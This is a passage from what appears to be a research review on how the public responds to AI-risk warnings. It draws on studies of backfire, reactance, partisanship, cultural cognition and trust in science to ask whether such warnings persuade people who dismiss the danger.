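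AI is not a completely partisan issue. In a 2026 poll, Navigator Research's *Views of AI and Data Centers*, 23% of Americans trusted Democrats more to handle AI and 25% trusted Republicans more. Many people may still hear a warning about AI without thinking of either party. The American participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments read their headlines when Republicans and Democrats had almost the same opinion of the best-known AI company. But someone who reads the same headlines today may connect them with a company that their own side likes or dislikes.

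But liking a company doesn't necessarily make people believe its warnings. Republicans rate OpenAI more highly than Democrats do, yet the conservatives in Engagious's groups were less impressed by warnings from Altman and other executives. Some Republicans may admire AI companies for their success and see talk of catastrophe as a distraction from it. Engagious's conservatives may also not have been typical Republicans. Either way, a campaign could pick the wrong messengers if it relied on their companies' reputation scores.

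The average effects in the older studies probably still show which way an article without a partisan label moves people, since nothing in the newer polls suggests that such articles have stopped persuading. Battiston and colleagues' finding of no difference by ideology is less likely to hold now, because their participants had few partisan cues about AI to draw on. If a partisan label works on AI warnings as it did in DiGiuseppe and Robison's ChatGPT conversations, it would reduce a warning's effect but not eliminate it.

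Ceiling effects also make new results harder to compare with old ones. More Democrats are now near the top of the worry scale, so a warning that persuaded both parties equally could appear to work better on Republicans. In 2023, the same warning might have appeared to work better on Democrats.

The simplest way to find out what has changed would be to repeat one of the 2024 experiments. Researchers could ask a new sample about their party and their concern about AI, then show them Hoes and Gilardi's original headlines, randomly telling some participants that a Republican or a Democratic politician had endorsed the warning. If the archived data also record party or ideology, comparing them with the new responses to the unlabelled headlines would show whether the two sides now respond differently to the same words. The endorsed versions would show how much a party label changes those responses.

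## Backfire and reactance among people who dismiss AI risk

The conservatives in Engagious's July focus groups remained unconvinced when AI company leaders warned of catastrophe. Backfire would mean that the warnings left them less worried than before, and nothing in the firm's account suggests that this happened. People who dismiss AI risk can also respond in several milder ways, which writers often call backfire too.

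### Four responses to a warning

An article warning about AI risk backfires only if it makes a reader's estimate of the risk fall. For example, a man who thinks such warnings are marketing may put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2%. If an article about losing control of AI lowers his estimate to 1%, it has backfired. If he still says 2%, it has not changed his estimate. He may also dismiss the article as weak even though his estimate rises to 2.2%, or come to dislike its author whether his estimate rises, falls or stays the same.

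Researchers sometimes use "backfire" loosely too. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations*, a study of short videos that teach people to spot manipulation, counts a drop in viewers' confidence as backfire. That is an unwelcome side effect, but it doesn't mean viewers came to believe the manipulation.

Even a lower second answer doesn't prove backfire, since the man might have said 1% the second time without reading anything. Guess and Coppock therefore define backfire, which they call backlash, relative to what people would have answered without the message. The control group here would have to be equally dismissive people who don't read it.

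Even then, comparing averages can show that a message backfired but can't rule it out. If the readers' average ends up further from the message's position than the control group's, the message must have backfired for at least some readers. If it ends up closer, the message may still have backfired for a few while persuading others enough to outweigh them.

Guess and Coppock checked whether their experiments hid backfire among some participants. If a message moves people in opposite directions, the treatment group's answers should vary more than the control group's. They found almost no extra variation on gun control or the death penalty. They found some on the minimum wage, but this could also mean that people moved by different amounts in the same direction.

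They also used machine learning to estimate the effect on each participant from that person's characteristics. It predicted that 93% would move toward information in favour of a policy and 77% toward information against it, and none of the predicted backfires was statistically distinguishable from zero. *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)* reports that ten reruns of the analysis gave figures between 97.7% and 99.6% instead of 93%.

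### How pressure can provoke resistance

The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the theory of reactance in 1966, arguing that people resist when something threatens a freedom they thought they had. According to the summary of his theory in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), which tests language models for human biases, the threat produces an unpleasant arousal that motivates people to win the freedom back. Reactance is stronger when the freedom matters more to them and when the threat seems more serious.

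An office worker who relies on a chatbot might read that she must stop using AI before it kills everyone. She feels the writer is trying to decide for her, so she gets irritated and starts thinking of objections. To restore her sense of freedom, she may use the chatbot more, tell herself that AI is harmless, or decide that the writer is a fool.

Only some of these reactions would count as backfire. *When communication meets reactance*, a post on the University of Hamburg blog Climate Matters, lists other reactions to climate messages, such as ignoring the message or voting for a different party. It also describes a study in which appeals for individual action lowered people's opinion of the expertise and integrity of both scientists and activists.

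Reactance theory suggests that calls to action should provoke more reactance than explanations. A demand to stop using chatbots threatens a specific freedom. Readers of an article on how people might lose control of AI aren't being told to give anything up, though they may still feel that someone is trying to make up their minds for them. No published experiment appears to have compared the two kinds of message in warnings about AI.

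Researchers have identified several features of a message that may trigger reactance:

- **Forceful or didactic wording.** *Polite But Boring?* (2026) summarises earlier findings that direct, lecturing messages can provoke reactance even in people who agree with the advice. PsyPost's *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* reports on a review of many experiments, which found that the particular combination of words matters more than the number of forceful ones. Results varied widely between experiments.
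- **A lack of explanation.** In *Don’t touch that dial*, an experiment with about 500 people on smart thermostats that change their own settings, people were angrier and had more negative thoughts when they got no justification for the change. The differences were about a third and two fifths of a standard deviation.
- **The means of delivery.** In the American half of *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, people who saw more risk in AI felt that political outreach by AI was a greater threat to their freedom. A campaign that used chatbots to warn about AI might therefore annoy the already worried more than the dismissive.

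Researchers usually measure reactance by asking people about it directly, with questions that James Dillard and Lijiang Shen developed in 2005. *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, for example, uses four statements about threatened freedom, such as "The message tried to pressure me." Participants also answer four questions about whether the message made them feel irritated, annoyed, aggravated or angry, and three about whether their thoughts were mostly unfavourable, negative or bad. The reactance score is the average of the anger and negative thought items.

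Dillard and Shen originally had people write down their thoughts. *Reactance to Social Authority in Entertainment-Education Media*, the plan for a large trial, replaces this with ratings because they are easier to collect from thousands of people. For AI warnings, the ratings could be misleading. Someone newly convinced that AI might kill everyone would probably describe their thoughts as "mostly bad" and score as if they had resisted the message. The questions about pressure and manipulation are a better measure of resistance.

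A better test is to give people the same argument in a calm version and a domineering one. If dismissive people resist only the domineering version, reactance is a likely cause. If they resist both equally, they probably object to the argument or its conclusion.

### The rise and retreat of the backfire effect

Guess and Coppock trace the idea of backfire to a 1944 study of American voters, which noted "several boomerangs" among people who resented what they had read or heard. Nyhan and Reifler's *When Corrections Fail* (2010) made the idea famous. In its experiment, conducted in autumn 2005, 130 students read a mock news article in which President George W. Bush spoke of the risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists. Some versions added that an official report had found no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction in Iraq.

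Among the 33 conservatives, 32% of those who read no correction believed that Iraq had such weapons just before the invasion, compared with 64% of those who read one. Among everyone else, the correction reduced belief from 22% to 13%. Nyhan and Reifler argued that distrust of the media couldn't explain the conservatives' response, since distrustful readers should have ignored the correction. But with so few conservatives, the increase amounts to about five students.

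When Nyhan and Reifler ran a simpler version the following spring, the correction made conservatives less likely to believe that Iraq had had the weapons. Attributing the article to the *New York Times* or Fox News made no detectable difference. Nyhan (2021) reports in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* that corrections backfired in two of the five experiments. He complains that news organisations turned this into a general rule that people ignore or twist unwelcome facts, which he and Reifler had not claimed in the study.

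Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then looked for the effect on a much larger scale. In an early draft, described by Poynter (2016), they tested corrections on 36 topics with 8,100 people. Only the correction about Iraqi weapons backfired, and whether it did depended on the wording. *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2017) expanded the tests to 52 issues and more than 10,100 people, and found no correction that reliably backfired. According to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections significantly improved accuracy on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives. Guess and Coppock also found no backfire in three experiments that tested arguments and evidence on policy.

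Unreliable questions may explain many of the earlier backfire results. In *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022) asked 920 people across two experiments to rate 21 false claims, such as that the British spread Marmite is mainly meat. About half then read corrections, and everyone rated the claims again three weeks later. No claim backfired more among people who had read the corrections than among those who hadn't.

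Some individuals did give higher ratings the second time, mostly on claims that people rated inconsistently even without a correction (correlations of −0.61 and −0.73 between reliability and backfire). How important people thought a claim was, or how strongly they had believed it, made no detectable difference. In an earlier review by some of the same researchers, 81% of reported backfires came from single-question measures, although these made up only half of all measures.

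Nyhan now calls backfire "extremely rare in practice" and thinks false beliefs persist for other reasons. Many people never see a correction, and the effects of corrections often fade. After Barack Obama released his birth certificate in April 2011, more Americans accepted that he was born in the United States, but by 2012 the share who did had fallen back to its earlier level. A warning about AI could likewise persuade dismissive people for a few weeks but have no effect a year later.

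Backfire may still occur in some circumstances. *Descriptive norms can "backfire" in hyper-polarized contexts* reports a backfire effect among Democrats who saw a message about mask-wearing that invoked a norm on Donald Trump's side. The first result was only moderately convincing (p = 0.027), so the researchers repeated the experiment with 990 Democrats who preferred Joe Biden. Coppock's theory doesn't cover group cues such as this norm.

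Attempts to inform people may also do harm without backfiring. *From emergence to amplification*, a review of efforts to counter health misinformation, cites two earlier reviews that found no risk of backfire. But it also cites research in which fact-checks and media literacy tips made people more suspicious of all information, true or false. Repeated warnings about AI hype or AI deception might have a similar effect, but that research didn't test them.

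This history is only indirect evidence of how people respond to AI warnings. Most of the experiments tested corrections of false claims about the past or present, whereas AI warnings are forecasts that nobody can check yet, so a dismissive reader can dispute them more easily. On the other hand, most people haven't spent years defending a position on AI, as many conservatives had on the Iraq war by 2005.

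### When counterarguments lowered estimates of AI risk

Katja Grace and Nathan Young ran an informal AI Impacts poll in 2024. In four rounds, they asked about 570 Americans to estimate the risk from AI before and after reading one of eleven arguments. In the first round, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 gave the same answer, which seems at first to show backfire.

But each argument in that round came with a list of counterarguments. People who lowered their estimates may have been persuaded by the counterarguments rather than reacting against the warnings. When Grace and Young removed the counterarguments, slightly more people moved up than down. If the warnings themselves had threatened people's sense of freedom, removing the counterarguments should not have changed the result.

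People who lowered their estimates also often said they found the argument fairly compelling, which angry readers don't usually say. The survey didn't measure anger or perceived pressure, though, so it can't rule out reactance in individual cases. It also can't establish backfire, because it had only 40 people and no control group in the first round.

People who lower their estimates aren't necessarily rejecting the message. The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising estimates. Participants read that experts give substantial credence to human extinction, with 5% as an example, but their own estimates started at an average of 24%. As one reader of the AI Impacts post pointed out, the 5% figure may have pulled estimates down. Someone at 24% who learns that experts are nearer 5% has a good reason to lower their estimate, even though the argument was meant to worry them.

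Some of the changes in people's estimates were probably noise. People changed their answers more often when they used a slider, perhaps because it's hard to select the same number twice. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 for how compelling it was, then cut their estimate from 26% to 0% and left a comment that didn't clearly explain why.

### What people who reject the warnings object to

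In 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, published the statement that most of the Harvard audience endorsed, which ranks AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 1,101 Americans whether they agreed with it and why. Its paper *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the comments of the 342 who disagreed by theme, and a comment could fit more than one theme.

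| Theme | Share of those who disagreed | What it denies |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36.0% | AI's place in the ranking |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% | Extinction, but not always other harms |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% | Present danger |
| People will stay in control | 8.8% | Loss of control |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% | Often nothing specific |
| AI isn't capable of it | 5.0% | That AI has the necessary abilities |
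| It's science fiction | 2.9% | That the scenario is realistic |
| AI has no body | 0.6% | That AI could act in the world |

Many of these people were not dismissive. Some objected only to the comparison, and one wrote that AI was "not nuclear war bad". At most about 41% of those who disagreed said that AI wouldn't cause extinction, would stay under control, wasn't capable of such harm, was science fiction or had no body, and the share is lower if some comments gave more than one of these reasons. An experiment that used disagreement with the CAIS statement to identify dismissive people would therefore include many who simply worry more about climate change. Younger people who disagreed were more likely than older ones to mention other priorities (43% against 28%).

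People's reasons for dismissing AI risk also suggest different replies. Someone who thinks AI can only do what people program it to do might change their mind after an explanation of how AI systems learn. The respondent who complained that they couldn't get Siri to take dictation may need to see what newer systems can do. AI has improved a great deal since 2023, so "not yet" is probably a less common objection now. Neither reply would do much to persuade someone who already accepts that AI is dangerous but thinks war is more urgent.

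None of the themes is resentment at being pressured or manipulated, although one respondent disliked "the fearful/pessimistic approach". This is only weak evidence against reactance, because the CAIS statement is a single calm sentence and people don't always know or report why they disagree. Rethink Priorities warns that some of the reasons may be rationalisations, so answering them might not change anyone's view. It also suggests that comparisons with nuclear war might provoke a backlash, but notes that people could reject the comparison and remain just as worried about AI.

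### Does talk of extinction make people deny the danger?

Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at the Seismic Foundation, argue that warnings of extinction put most people off. They rely mainly on terror management theory. According to this theory, reminders of death cause deep anxiety, and people protect themselves by clinging to their worldview and self-esteem and by minimising, avoiding or rejecting the reminder. If so, a slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" would get attention at first, but most people would then dismiss it.

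They add two other obstacles: people underestimate exponential growth, so rapid AI progress seems unrealistic to them, and people struggle to relate to dangers nobody has experienced. As evidence from outside the laboratory, they point out that few people search the internet for "AI extinction" despite years of publicity. Low search interest could reflect defensive avoidance, but it could also mean that people don't care or already know enough from the news.

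People who read Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about AI as a threat to humanity became more concerned than a control group, which would be unlikely if extinction messages usually caused denial. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* had no control group, but many more audience members raised their risk estimates than lowered them after hearing the case from the book whose title Trippenbach and colleagues use as their example. Those whose estimates rose more also tended to become more confident in them (a correlation of 0.29), which doesn't look like denial.

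Two studies on other subjects tested fear more directly. In their first experiment, Nyhan and Reifler asked some students to write about their own death and others to write about watching television. Thinking about death did not increase belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction or change the effect of the correction, but the experiment had 130 students and could have missed a modest difference. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* used more reliable measures to repeat an earlier study and did not reproduce a backfire effect that had been attributed to fear.

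Terror management theory may predict denial of AI risk only among some people. If a reminder of death makes people cling to their worldview, those who already distrust technology companies should become more worried about AI, and only those who put their faith in technology should become less worried. Average concern could therefore rise even if some people became less worried. To test this, researchers would need to estimate the effect separately among people who start out dismissive.

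The avoidance part of the argument is harder to reject. Researchers show participants the message in an experiment, but people at home can scroll past it. Trippenbach and colleagues also mainly want people to act, and in their own test, extinction messages ranked last when people chose which would most move them to do something. It's quite possible that a warning about extinction makes its readers more worried but attracts fewer readers or volunteers than one about jobs.

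### Evidence on the dismissive alone

No published experiment on AI risk appears to report effects separately for people who dismiss the risk. In a study by Battiston and colleagues, a speech about lost jobs raised concern mostly among people who had been optimistic about AI, which is the opposite of backfire. But people who are optimistic about jobs haven't necessarily rejected the case for existential risk.

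The Forecasting Research Institute studied people who had clearly considered the case for AI risk. It brought together 22 forecasters and specialists to discuss their disagreements at length. Some put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Neither side moved much toward the other, as Rosenberg reports in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025). Most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events, so they are hardly typical of the public. The study also had no control group, so small changes in their estimates would be hard to interpret. Even an argument that doubled a typical sceptic's estimate would have raised it only to about 0.24%.

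The closest comparison comes from climate change. *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information* asked climate sceptics and climate advocates to predict how news articles would affect sceptics, then measured the actual effects. Both groups expected 35 of the articles to backfire. Sceptics expected another 21 to backfire, while advocates expected them to persuade. Both sets of articles increased sceptics' acceptance of climate change by similar amounts, mainly by changing their beliefs.

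If the finding about climate sceptics also holds for AI, campaigners shouldn't rely on their own instincts or on dismissive people's predictions to judge which warnings will backfire. But climate sceptics have usually heard years of argument, and their views follow party lines more closely than views on AI do. The finding is some evidence against backfire among people who dismiss AI risk, though it can't replace a direct test.

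A test for reactance would first use several questions to identify people who had heard the case for AI risk and rejected it. Researchers would then randomly assign them to read an unrelated text, a calm explanation of the risk, or the same explanation with commands such as "you must act now". Participants would then type their own estimates of the risk, so that those who started low could still go lower, and say whether the text had tried to pressure them. Reactance would be the likely explanation if only the version with commands lowered estimates below those of people who read the unrelated text, and its readers also felt more pressured.

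## Science literacy, trust in science and cultural values

Climate researchers have found that people who know more science can disagree more about the risks of climate change. Their explanation, cultural cognition, is that people fit their perceptions of risk to the values of the groups they belong to. If cultural cognition applies to AI, a warning could divide well-informed people the most, contrary to the assumption, sometimes made by people who worry about AI, that those who dismiss the danger would worry too if they understood more science. No experiment on AI warnings appears to have tested this, so the evidence comes from other issues and from surveys of what people already think about AI.

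### How values could shape fear

The theory places people on two scales, which go back to a 1982 book by Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky. The first runs from hierarchy to equality. People at the hierarchical end accept a society in which authority follows fixed rankings based on traits such as gender, race and class, while egalitarians want to reduce those differences. The second runs from individualism to community. Individualists think people should look after themselves without interference, and communitarians think society should secure everyone's welfare, even if that limits individual choice.

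Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) describe in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change* how these values could affect judgments about danger. Hierarchical individualists value commerce and industry, and they sense that governments would restrict both if everyone took environmental risks seriously. Egalitarian communitarians blame commerce and industry for inequality, so they readily believe that industry is dangerous.

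Letting values settle a factual question can make sense for an individual. An oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who worries about climate change might lose his coworkers' goodwill, and so might an English professor in Boston who calls the scientific consensus a hoax. Neither person's opinion noticeably affects the climate. Each is therefore better off believing what their peers believe, although everyone suffers if the public as a whole gets the answer wrong.

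Skill matters because fitting evidence to a group's position takes effort. A person who is good with numbers can find a flaw in an unwelcome study, or support in a welcome one, that others would miss. On this account, the most skilled people on each side should disagree the most. Kahan and colleagues contrast this with the "science comprehension thesis", which holds that people underestimate climate change because they know little science and rely on mental shortcuts. If that thesis is right, people with more knowledge and skill should be more worried and less divided.

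### Climate change and nuclear power

Kahan and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of 1,540 American adults, who rated the risk of climate change from 0 to 10. Participants also answered questions on basic science, such as whether antibiotics kill viruses, and 14 word problems that measured numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers. In one problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. (The ball costs 5 cents, not 10.)

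Concern about climate change was slightly lower among people with more science literacy (a correlation of −0.05) and more numeracy (−0.09). Values made a far bigger difference: hierarchical individualists gave climate change an average risk rating of 3.15, while egalitarian communitarians gave it 7.4. When the researchers combined science literacy and numeracy into one score, higher scores correlated with more concern among egalitarian communitarians (0.08) and less among hierarchical individualists (−0.12). The gap between the two groups therefore grew as scores rose, as it did for nuclear power.

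The interaction that made the study famous is small. The score accounted for less than 1% of the variation in concern in one group (r = 0.08) and about 1.4% in the other (r = −0.12). Most of the four-point gap must have existed among low scorers too.

Nobody in the study by Kahan and colleagues read a message. People who follow politics closely may learn both more science and what their side thinks, without using the science to defend anything. The researchers called their interpretation provisional and said it needed to be tested in experiments.

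### Issues that have sides and issues that don't

The pattern recurs on some other issues. In *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, Drummond and Fischhoff (2017) used a large national survey to compare six issues. Americans' beliefs about climate change, stem cell research, the Big Bang and human evolution followed their political or religious identity, and more so among people with more education and science knowledge. The survey showed little sign of this for nanotechnology and genetically modified food. Many people dislike genetically modified food, but that doesn't mark them as conservative or liberal.

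Savadori, Dickson and colleagues (2022), in *The polarizing impact of numeracy, economic literacy, and science literacy*, found a similar gap outside the United States on a nonscientific subject, immigration. They surveyed 551 residents of Trento, in northern Italy. Using a regression, they estimated that the gap between egalitarian communitarians and hierarchical individualists was 0.33 points on a five-point scale among people who answered one of five numeracy questions correctly, and 0.89 points among those who answered all five correctly.

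Nearly all of that growth came from egalitarian communitarians, who viewed immigration more favourably the more numerate they were. Hierarchical individualists held about the same view whatever their score. The results for economic and scientific knowledge look similar. This fits cultural cognition only partly, because skilled hierarchical individualists should also have found better arguments for their side. Savadori and colleagues also cite a study of COVID-19 in which numeracy no longer predicted polarization once the researchers accounted for verbal ability, so the apparent effect of numeracy may come from a more general ability.

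People can also become more extreme about a subject that doesn't divide them by political party. *Contested science* reports that 11.9% of participants held a stronger version of their original view on climate change after considering evidence, as did 8.8% on nanotechnology. The climate change group came from across the range of opinion, while almost all of the nanotechnology group had started out believing strongly in its benefits. If AI resembles nanotechnology, a report that discusses both risks and benefits might make some enthusiasts more enthusiastic without dividing people by party.

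### The skin cream puzzle

*Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017) tested whether skilled people twist evidence to suit their side, something a survey can't show. Participants interpreted the results of an invented study. Some saw a study of a skin cream, and others saw the same numbers presented as a study of gun control.

The puzzle is harder than it looks. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* gives a version with these figures:

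| Cities | Crime rose | Crime fell | Share where crime rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| With gun control | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Without gun control | 107 | 21 | 84% |

The shares in the last column suggest that gun control reduces crime, but people often compare 223 with 107 and mistakenly conclude that it increases crime. According to the theory, a numerate opponent of gun control likes that conclusion and stops there, while a numerate supporter dislikes it, checks the proportions and finds the right answer.

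In the 2017 experiment, numerate people did much better than others on the skin cream version. On the gun control version, answers split along political lines, and the split was widest among the most numerate. This is the strongest evidence that skill increases bias, because participants judged evidence they were given rather than reporting existing opinions.

Later tests have mostly failed to replicate this result. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, cite one successful replication, in Australia, along with six failures and three mixed results. The original researchers had objected that failed replications used small samples of people who were easy to recruit. One failure, by Ballarini and Sloman, came from a study designed mainly to test a way of reducing bias. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Getting the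 Most Out of Replication Studies* uses it as an example of how not to evaluate a replication.

Stagnaro and colleagues answered the objection about samples by recruiting 2,355 Americans from a nationally representative panel, which one of the original researchers had confirmed was good enough. They tested gun control and four other divisive subjects. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to solve the puzzle when the right answer suited their politics, but numeracy helped about equally whether it did or not (the interaction was almost exactly zero). On gun control, the less numerate half showed a 19-point bias towards their own side, and the more numerate half a bias of about 2 points. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but it was the opposite of what the theory predicts.

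Researchers don't always agree on what counts as a replication. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, tested 746 Western Europeans on immigration, using the two value scales. They reported reproducing the effect but found no extra polarization among highly numerate people. Stagnaro and colleagues count the published version as a failed replication. *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* found that numerate people treated two invented studies more even-handedly, but its results were inconclusive on whether numeracy affected how much people's own attitudes swayed them.

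People probably judge evidence somewhat in favour of their own side, but it is doubtful that better reasoners do this more. The widening gaps in surveys are better evidence of what people believe than of how they reason. It is therefore less likely that a numerate sceptic's reasoning ability will lead them to resist a sound argument about AI risk.

### AI before and after it takes sides

According to the theory of cultural cognition, values and party should have little connection with how risky people think AI is as long as their friends don't expect a particular opinion on it. The connection should be no stronger among people who know more science. If worry about AI comes to mark someone as belonging to one side, the sides should start to differ in how risky they think AI is. The difference should be largest among the most knowledgeable people, because they know best what their side thinks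 and how to defend it.

If attitudes to AI followed the same pattern as attitudes to climate change, egalitarians and communitarians would be the worried side, since AI makes large companies richer, and hierarchical individualists would resist warnings that invite regulation. O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (*What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, 2023) surveyed 3,524 American adults in May 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Individualists supported the use of AI more than other people did, as the climate pattern suggests. But so did egalitarians, who tend to be more sceptical of new technologies. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that egalitarians may have expected automated systems to weaken unfair hierarchies. If so, news that AI reproduces society's biases would have been especially unwelcome to them.

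The researchers' model explained 26% of the variation in how much people thought AI would benefit society, but only 11% without the effects of values. This 15-point difference overstates the role of hierarchy and individualism, because the model also counted general risk aversion and scepticism about technology as values. One statement in the scepticism measure was "I am worried about where all this technology is leading", which is so close to a question about AI that it would predict people's answers whatever their culture.

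O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also surveyed 425 students finishing a graduate course in AI. These students were much more positive about AI than the public, but values generally pushed opinions in the same direction in both groups. Expertise had not obviously divided opinion on AI along cultural lines. But the comparison was exploratory, and the students were younger, richer and far more often male than the public, so they only imperfectly represent knowledgeable Americans.

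Conservatives in the 2021 survey were more hesitant about using AI and less supportive of government regulation of it. Greater worry about AI may therefore not come with greater support for regulation.

People's views of AI scientists were only weakly related to political ideology, even after ChatGPT arrived. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) asked national samples 13 questions about the scientists' competence, honesty, caution and other qualities. The table shows how much more favourably liberals rated the scientists than conservatives did on a five-point scale, and how much of the variation in answers ideology explained.

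| Subject | Survey | Liberal–conservative gap | Variation explained by ideology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate science | November 2023 | 1.32 | 31% |
| Science in general | February 2024 | 0.85 | 20% |
| Science in general | February 2025 | 0.85 | 17% |
| AI science | February 2024 | 0.48 | 7% |
| AI science | February 2025 | 0.28 | 2% |

Ideology also predicted support for federal funding of climate science and of science in general, but not of AI research. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*, Walter says AI has not become politicized in the United States, "at least not yet". But the survey measured what people think of scientists, not how much they fear AI. A liberal might admire the people who build AI systems and still think the systems could escape their control.

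A University of Wisconsin survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025 found that 48.7% of Democrats and 47.0% of Republicans thought AI would be very or extremely risky for society (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*). The share also barely differed by education. It was 48.3% among people who had gone no further than high school and 48.1% among those with a four-year degree.

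The flat result for education is compatible with cultural cognition. In the 2012 climate study, concern barely changed with science literacy overall because the two groups moved in opposite directions. To rule that out for AI, researchers would have to compare Democrats with Republicans at each level of education. The tiny gap between the parties is better evidence against cultural cognition, since a gap that was small among the less educated and large among graduates would normally show up in the party averages.

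All three AI surveys fit the first half of the prediction, which covers the case where AI has no group meaning. It may now be possible to test the second half. In YouGov's September 2026 poll, Democrats were 24 points more likely than Republicans to call AI's risks very serious. If worry about AI has become a sign of group identity, that gap should be wider among people who can solve the bat and ball problem. If the gap is about the same at every level of skill, party cues or different news sources would explain it better than cultural cognition.

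### Whether literacy changes the response to a message

Knowledgeable people could be the most divided about AI and still respond to a new warning in the same way. Testing this requires an experiment that measures science literacy before giving participants the warning.

Two experiments on other subjects did something similar, and in both, literacy made people more discriminating. In *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, participants judged a disputed scientific claim. On average, they believed the claim less when the person disputing it was an expert in the field (5.54, compared with 6.19 for a non-expert) and more when that person had a vested interest (6.06, compared with 5.67 without one). Only people with greater science literacy took expertise and vested interests into account.

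If the same holds for AI, science-literate people would discount a warning from a company chief executive and give more weight to one from an independent researcher, while other people would respond similarly to both. Science-literate people could then appear resistant to warnings about AI in an experiment that used only the executive, and receptive in one that used only the researcher.

The other experiment, reported in *Conditioning Public Opinion Perceptions by “Survey Methods 101”*, taught people how to tell good opinion polls from bad ones. The lessons had more effect on people with greater science literacy, and the effect didn't depend on whether a poll's results matched what people already thought. Education also seemed to strengthen the effect, but not after the researchers controlled for science literacy and other characteristics. How good people thought they were with numbers made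 no difference to the effect.

Neither experiment tested a danger that divides the public, which is where cultural cognition theory predicts that skill does harm. Still, the results suggest that scientifically literate people may respond more to a careful argument about AI and less to a poor one. They are also more likely to have met the argument already, which would reduce its effect on them. These two tendencies could cancel out, so finding no average difference between more and less literate people wouldn't prove that literacy is irrelevant.

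### Trust in science

Trusting science is different from knowing it, and the two can affect opinion differently. Someone can trust scientists without knowing whether electrons are smaller than atoms. In Drummond's study, greater knowledge was associated with more division on the contested issues. But Drummond told PsyPost (2017) that on all the issues studied, people with more trust in the scientific community were more likely to agree with the scientific consensus. This was true of both liberals and conservatives, and of both religious liberals and fundamentalists.

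Trust in scientists should make people more worried about climate change, because scientists describe a danger that other people cause. But scientists also build AI, so trust in them could either make their warnings about it more credible or make AI look safer by suggesting that competent people are in charge.

Eom and colleagues found signs of the reassuring effect in their survey, though mainly on perceived benefits. They divided respondents by how much authority each gave science, measured by a combination of trust in scientific knowledge, deference to scientists in public decisions, and belief that science and technology benefit society.

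| Answer | Low authority | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI very or extremely risky for society | 52.9% | 44.4% | 48.4% |
| AI very or extremely beneficial for society | 18.0% | 22.1% | 36.6% |
| Support research involving AI | 50.2% | 58.6% | 74.9% |

People who gave science the most authority were twice as likely as those who gave it the least to expect large benefits from AI, but only slightly less likely to see large risks. Part of the difference in expected benefits is built into the measure, since anyone who thinks technology is good for society will probably think the same of AI.

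These figures can't show who would respond more to a warning. Suppose a trusting person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and a distrustful person puts it at 30%. The trusting person gives a scientist's warning a likelihood ratio of 4, and the distrustful person gives it 1.3. Under Bayes' rule, the trusting person's estimate rises to 31% and the distrustful person's to 36%. Trust goes with lower worry both before and after the warning, even though the trusting person's estimate rose by more than three times as many percentage points.

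Trust in scientists can also make messages in favour of AI more persuasive. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which telling people about a scientific consensus increased their support for AI. Prominent scientists disagree about catastrophic risk, so people who trust scientists could become more or less worried depending on which ones they hear.

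A general question about trust in science may also be a poor measure of trust in AI scientists. In Walter and colleagues' 2025 survey, scientists in general scored 3.56 out of 5 for trustworthiness and AI scientists scored 2.97. A person who believes a doctor about vaccines may not believe an AI researcher about AI. This might help explain why citing a scientist made so little difference in Brodeur and colleagues' experiment.

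### Why researchers have to measure trust first

Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, experience, and innovation*, found that general trust in science and experience of using chatbots were among the main characteristics associated with Americans' concerns about AI. Concern about AI can shape trust as well as be shaped by it, so the influence may run in either direction.

The same three researchers ran the May 2024 experiment published in *Science Communication*. Reading an article about the risks of AI also lowered participants' faith in science, by 0.22 points on a seven-point scale, while reading one about its benefits had no significant effect. Participants judged whether science can overcome almost any problem or replaces old problems with new ones, so the question measured optimism about science more than belief in what scientists say. High answers on the original scale meant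 less optimism, so the researchers presumably reversed it before reporting a fall. The risk article also increased agreement, by 0.31 points, that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI applications.

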